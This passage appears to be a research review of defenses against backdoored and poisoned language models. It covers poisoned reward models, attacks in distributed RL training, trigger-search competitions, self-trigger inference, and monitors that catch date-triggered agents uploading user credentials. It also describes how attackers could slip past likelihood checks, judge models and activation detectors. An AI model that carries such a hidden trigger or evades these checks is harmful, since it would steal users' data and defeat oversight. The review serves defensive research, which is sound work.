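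Comparing a suspect reward model with a clean one helps only if the developer knows what to test. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned models matched the clean one on ordinary pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. But when a planted answer was paired with the originally preferred one, the clean model scored the planted answer higher 22% of the time, compared with 88% for the poisoned models.

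Second annotators could reveal a trigger word if the developer compared how often they disputed the labels on prompts containing different words. If they disputed 30% of honest labels and 70% of swapped ones, they would dispute about 148 of the labels on 212 poisoned pairs with SUDO in the prompt, compared with about 64 if the labels were honest. A trigger based on topic or tone would be harder to spot than a single word. No published experiment seems to have tested second annotators against poisoned preference labels. *SAFER* (2025) instead examines a reward model's internal features to find problematic labels.

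Some developers use a language model to rewrite outside data, which can remove a trigger word but may not remove a trigger topic. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested this with poisoned benchmark questions whose trigger was the topic of AI. Three language models paraphrased the questions, and a filter then removed those too close to the originals. At least 99.58% of the remaining examples still contained the trigger.

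A filter for harmful requests would remove few legitimate math and coding prompts, since these rarely contain such requests. It might well catch the poisoned prompts of Guo and colleagues, each of which includes a harmful request and a long instruction. Their experiments did not test this, as they covered only defenses that act on the finished model.

### Submitted completions

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses for training in which participants exchange completions. If everyone trains the same model, an honest completion must be one the model could have produced. In their experiments, participants sampled each token from the model's 50 most likely candidates, so a recipient can run a submitted completion through the model once and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. This likelihood check takes little compute and should reject almost no honest completions.

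The defense stopped the planted phrase and the unwanted code library, but not the false sum, probably because 5 is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also failed against unnecessarily long reasoning, because the attacker takes those completions from the model itself. In a network like SAPO, where participants train different models, each recipient would need a copy of every other participant's model.

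Exact reproduction would be a much stricter check, but Blagoev and colleagues did not implement it. If all computers produce identical results and the random seed for each completion is public, a recipient can regenerate the completion and reject any submission that differs by even one token. The false sum would then pass only if the model made the mistake on its own. Long answers are harder to stop, because an attacker who can choose the seed could try 80 seeds and submit the longest result, so the network would also have to assign the seeds.

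Another defense, a judge model, works even if participants train different models. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, writes a short criticism of each completion, then accepts or rejects the completion. Rejected completions get a reward of 0, so they count as failures.

The judge stopped the phrase and code attacks. The false sum spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. Long answers again passed the judge because they were correct and relevant. Limiting length would help, but the limit would have to suit the task.

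Blagoev and colleagues also measured how often different judges accepted each kind of completion.

| Judge | False sum | Planted phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, writes a criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14B, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7B, writes a criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32B, writes a criticism first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that worked best against both attacks also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions, which came from the dataset's worked answers. In training, good solutions rejected this way would count as failures. The 32B judge did better on honest solutions and on the false sum, but it often failed to flag the irrelevant phrase.

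Two defenses that need fewer resources failed. One was a KL penalty, which barely hindered the phrase attack with $\beta$ at either 0.01 or 0.1. The penalty applies to any departure from the starting model, whether the new behavior is a planted phrase or a better way to solve problems. A penalty strong enough to block the phrase would probably also block much of the useful learning.

Blagoev and colleagues also let the 1.5B models judge incoming completions themselves. Early in training, the models seldom produced a readable verdict, and later they accepted everything. Their reward depended on the completions they accepted, not on whether their verdicts were correct, so training favored accepting anything that scored well.

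Rejecting completions with unusual rewards, an idea from other kinds of distributed training, would discard the rare successes that a weak model needs to learn from.

None of the attackers in these experiments knew about the defenses. An attacker who did could look for behaviors that pass the likelihood check, as the false sum does by accident, or add text that causes the judge to accept a completion.

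### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Rando and colleagues held a competition in 2024 to find the triggers in five LLaMA-2 7B models, each with a different jailbreak backdoor. Teams looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the models' answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of 12 submissions reached −33.4. The runner-up reached −29.7, finding one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

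Both teams could compare five closely related models, which an auditor would rarely be able to do. The models came from the same base model and had different triggers, so the tokens in a model's trigger tended to be the ones whose vectors differed most from those in the other four models. For four of the models, the winning team used this comparison to reduce 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. The third-placed team did not use it and scored −20.4. The backdoors were also deliberately strong, and the organizers revealed that some triggers were readable English.

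A string can also score well without being the trigger. For one model, the winners found a string that made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, although the two had no tokens in common.

Khilar compares the suspect model with clean models given the same kind of fine-tuning. The method ranks words by how much the suspect model's weights differ from a clean model's, adjusting for how much clean models differ from one another. In all 15 runs on four small models (up to 494 million parameters), the top-ranked word belonged to the trigger. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar tested only the unadjusted version, which failed in all three runs.

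Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, assume a defender who has the model's weights and knows which harmful behavior to look for, but has neither clean models nor the training data. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In an accompanying post on the forum LessWrong, they argue that the defender needs to know the behavior because models have countless harmless features that resemble backdoors. For example, a request to respond in Spanish reliably changes the output.

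Three methods that use a model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, and produced general jailbreaks instead. In a simpler search, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidates one by one, including the planted trigger, and ranked them by attack success. The search recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. This shows that a defender could recognize the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. A defender could eventually find a one-word trigger by searching the whole vocabulary, but there is no complete list of phrases, topics or writing styles to search. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers based on features of a text remain hard to detect.

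The LessWrong post also describes a search that measures how sharply each candidate trigger disturbs the weights responsible for refusals. The search recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient methods.

Some poisoned models looked suspicious even when the trigger was unknown. Many unrelated words also made them comply with harmful requests, and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by as much as 10 points. Hughes and colleagues point out that such crude backdoors would probably never reach a released product. A more careful attack might leave fewer signs, since Guo and colleagues' poisoned models had nearly normal scores.

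### Training a model to state its own trigger

A poisoned model usually can't name its trigger when asked. It has learned to produce the behavior when the trigger appears, but not to infer the trigger from the behavior. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to make that inference.

They first fine-tuned each poisoned model on its original training examples together with reversed copies, in which the model predicts the prompt from the answer. In the GRPO stage that followed, the model guessed a trigger and the trainer tried the guess on ten prompts, such as harmful requests. If the guess worked on a share $s$ of them, the reward was

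$$R = \frac{s\,(1+\ell)}{2},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a guess of one token and falls to 0.525 for 20 tokens. A one-token guess that always works therefore earns 1, and a 20-token guess that always works earns 0.76.

The defender now faces the attacker's usual problem, since training can't reinforce the right guess until the model produces it. In one run, the model guessed the correct trigger 13 times, too rarely to learn it. Shen and colleagues solved this by saving promising guesses and reusing them in later groups.

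Shen and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor, all planted through supervised fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses rose from less than 0.01 to between 0.54 and 1. They then trained the poisoned models to behave safely when the guessed triggers were present, which reduced attack success from between 54% and 100% to at most 5.1%. This training also lowered the scores of three of the four chat models by between 4 and 16 points on a test of whether they refuse harmless requests. A filter that checked incoming prompts for the guessed triggers classified 89% to 100% of prompts correctly.

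The method assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal and still has the poisoned training data, but the defender does not need to know which examples are poisoned. The data is necessary because reinforcement learning failed without the reversed copies, and people who download a model seldom have its training data. If a backdoor was planted through verifiable rewards, the poisoned dataset contains no harmful answers to reverse, so a developer would have to use completions saved during training. Shen and colleagues did not test this approach, nor did they test their method against an attacker who prepared for it.

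### Monitoring behavior and internal activity

A defender can also look for the harmful behavior itself. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to make agents upload a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year, then tested four ways to detect this.

In one test, a monitor that checks each command before it runs caught every malicious one. A small classifier screens all commands, and a language model reads the conversation and reviews the most serious alarms. The classifier alone would have flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands, but the two together flagged only 1.73%, with an average delay of half a second. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms daily. The test used the same malicious command in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate may not carry over to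 other commands.

Anyone with the weights can sample from the model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. At the highest temperature Pallakonda and colleagues tested, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger. Models trained only on the clean data never did so in 12,000 trials. The researchers knew which command to look for, but an auditor might not.

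Some poisoned models also received extra GRPO training that discouraged the command when the trigger was absent. In the 4B model, this lowered the rate at the highest temperature from 2.96% to as little as 2.06%. This training was not meant to defeat the test, and an attacker who knew about the test could train against it more directly.

The poisoned models' weights moved further from the original model's than those of a clean model trained the same way. The largest shift was 2.2 times the clean model's for the 4B model and 1.5 times for the 8B model. But this comparison requires knowing the training recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misstate. Standard tests of truthfulness, bias and safety did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones because the tests don't contain the trigger.

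For game-playing and control agents, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports a rare test in which the attacker knew the defense. The defense, which came from earlier work, removes features from the game screen that don't occur in normal play. In Breakout, it erased a trigger that was a white square in the corner, but it failed when the trigger was a missing tile, which the researchers had chosen because it blends into the game.

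They then developed a detector that learns the normal range of activity for each of the agent's neurons from 10,000 clean episodes in a small grid world and flags an episode when too many neurons leave that range. The best version caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. These rates may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers tried nine versions with 80 thresholds each. They also did not test an attacker who tries to keep the activity normal. Hughes and colleagues have since trained language models to match the activations of clean models on poisoned examples.

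### Defenses tested on a backdoor from verifiable rewards

Researchers have tried most of these methods for language models only on backdoors planted through supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues compared four defenses against backdoors planted in Qwen2.5-3B through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, with 200 poisoned samples for each backdoor. RPO and Self-Reminder add text to the prompt to encourage safe answers. As the model writes, CleanGen compares its token probabilities with those of a reference model and replaces suspicious tokens. CROW retrains the model so that its internal states change more consistently from layer to layer.

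| Defense | Attack success, supervised backdoor | Attack success, RLVR backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | 23.5% | 61.0% |

Without a defense, the two success rates were 78.8% and 68.9%. CleanGen and CROW therefore removed most of the supervised backdoor but little of the other. With only 50 supervised examples, they reduced attack success further, to 19.5% and 16.0%.

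Guo and colleagues explain that supervised training creates a shallow link between trigger and answer, whereas reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do. Another possible explanation is that the two triggers differ. A defense based on detecting abnormal reactions may detect little when the trigger is an instruction that a clean model also sometimes obeys.

The RLVR attack was not designed to evade these four defenses, so an attacker who prepared for them might do better still.
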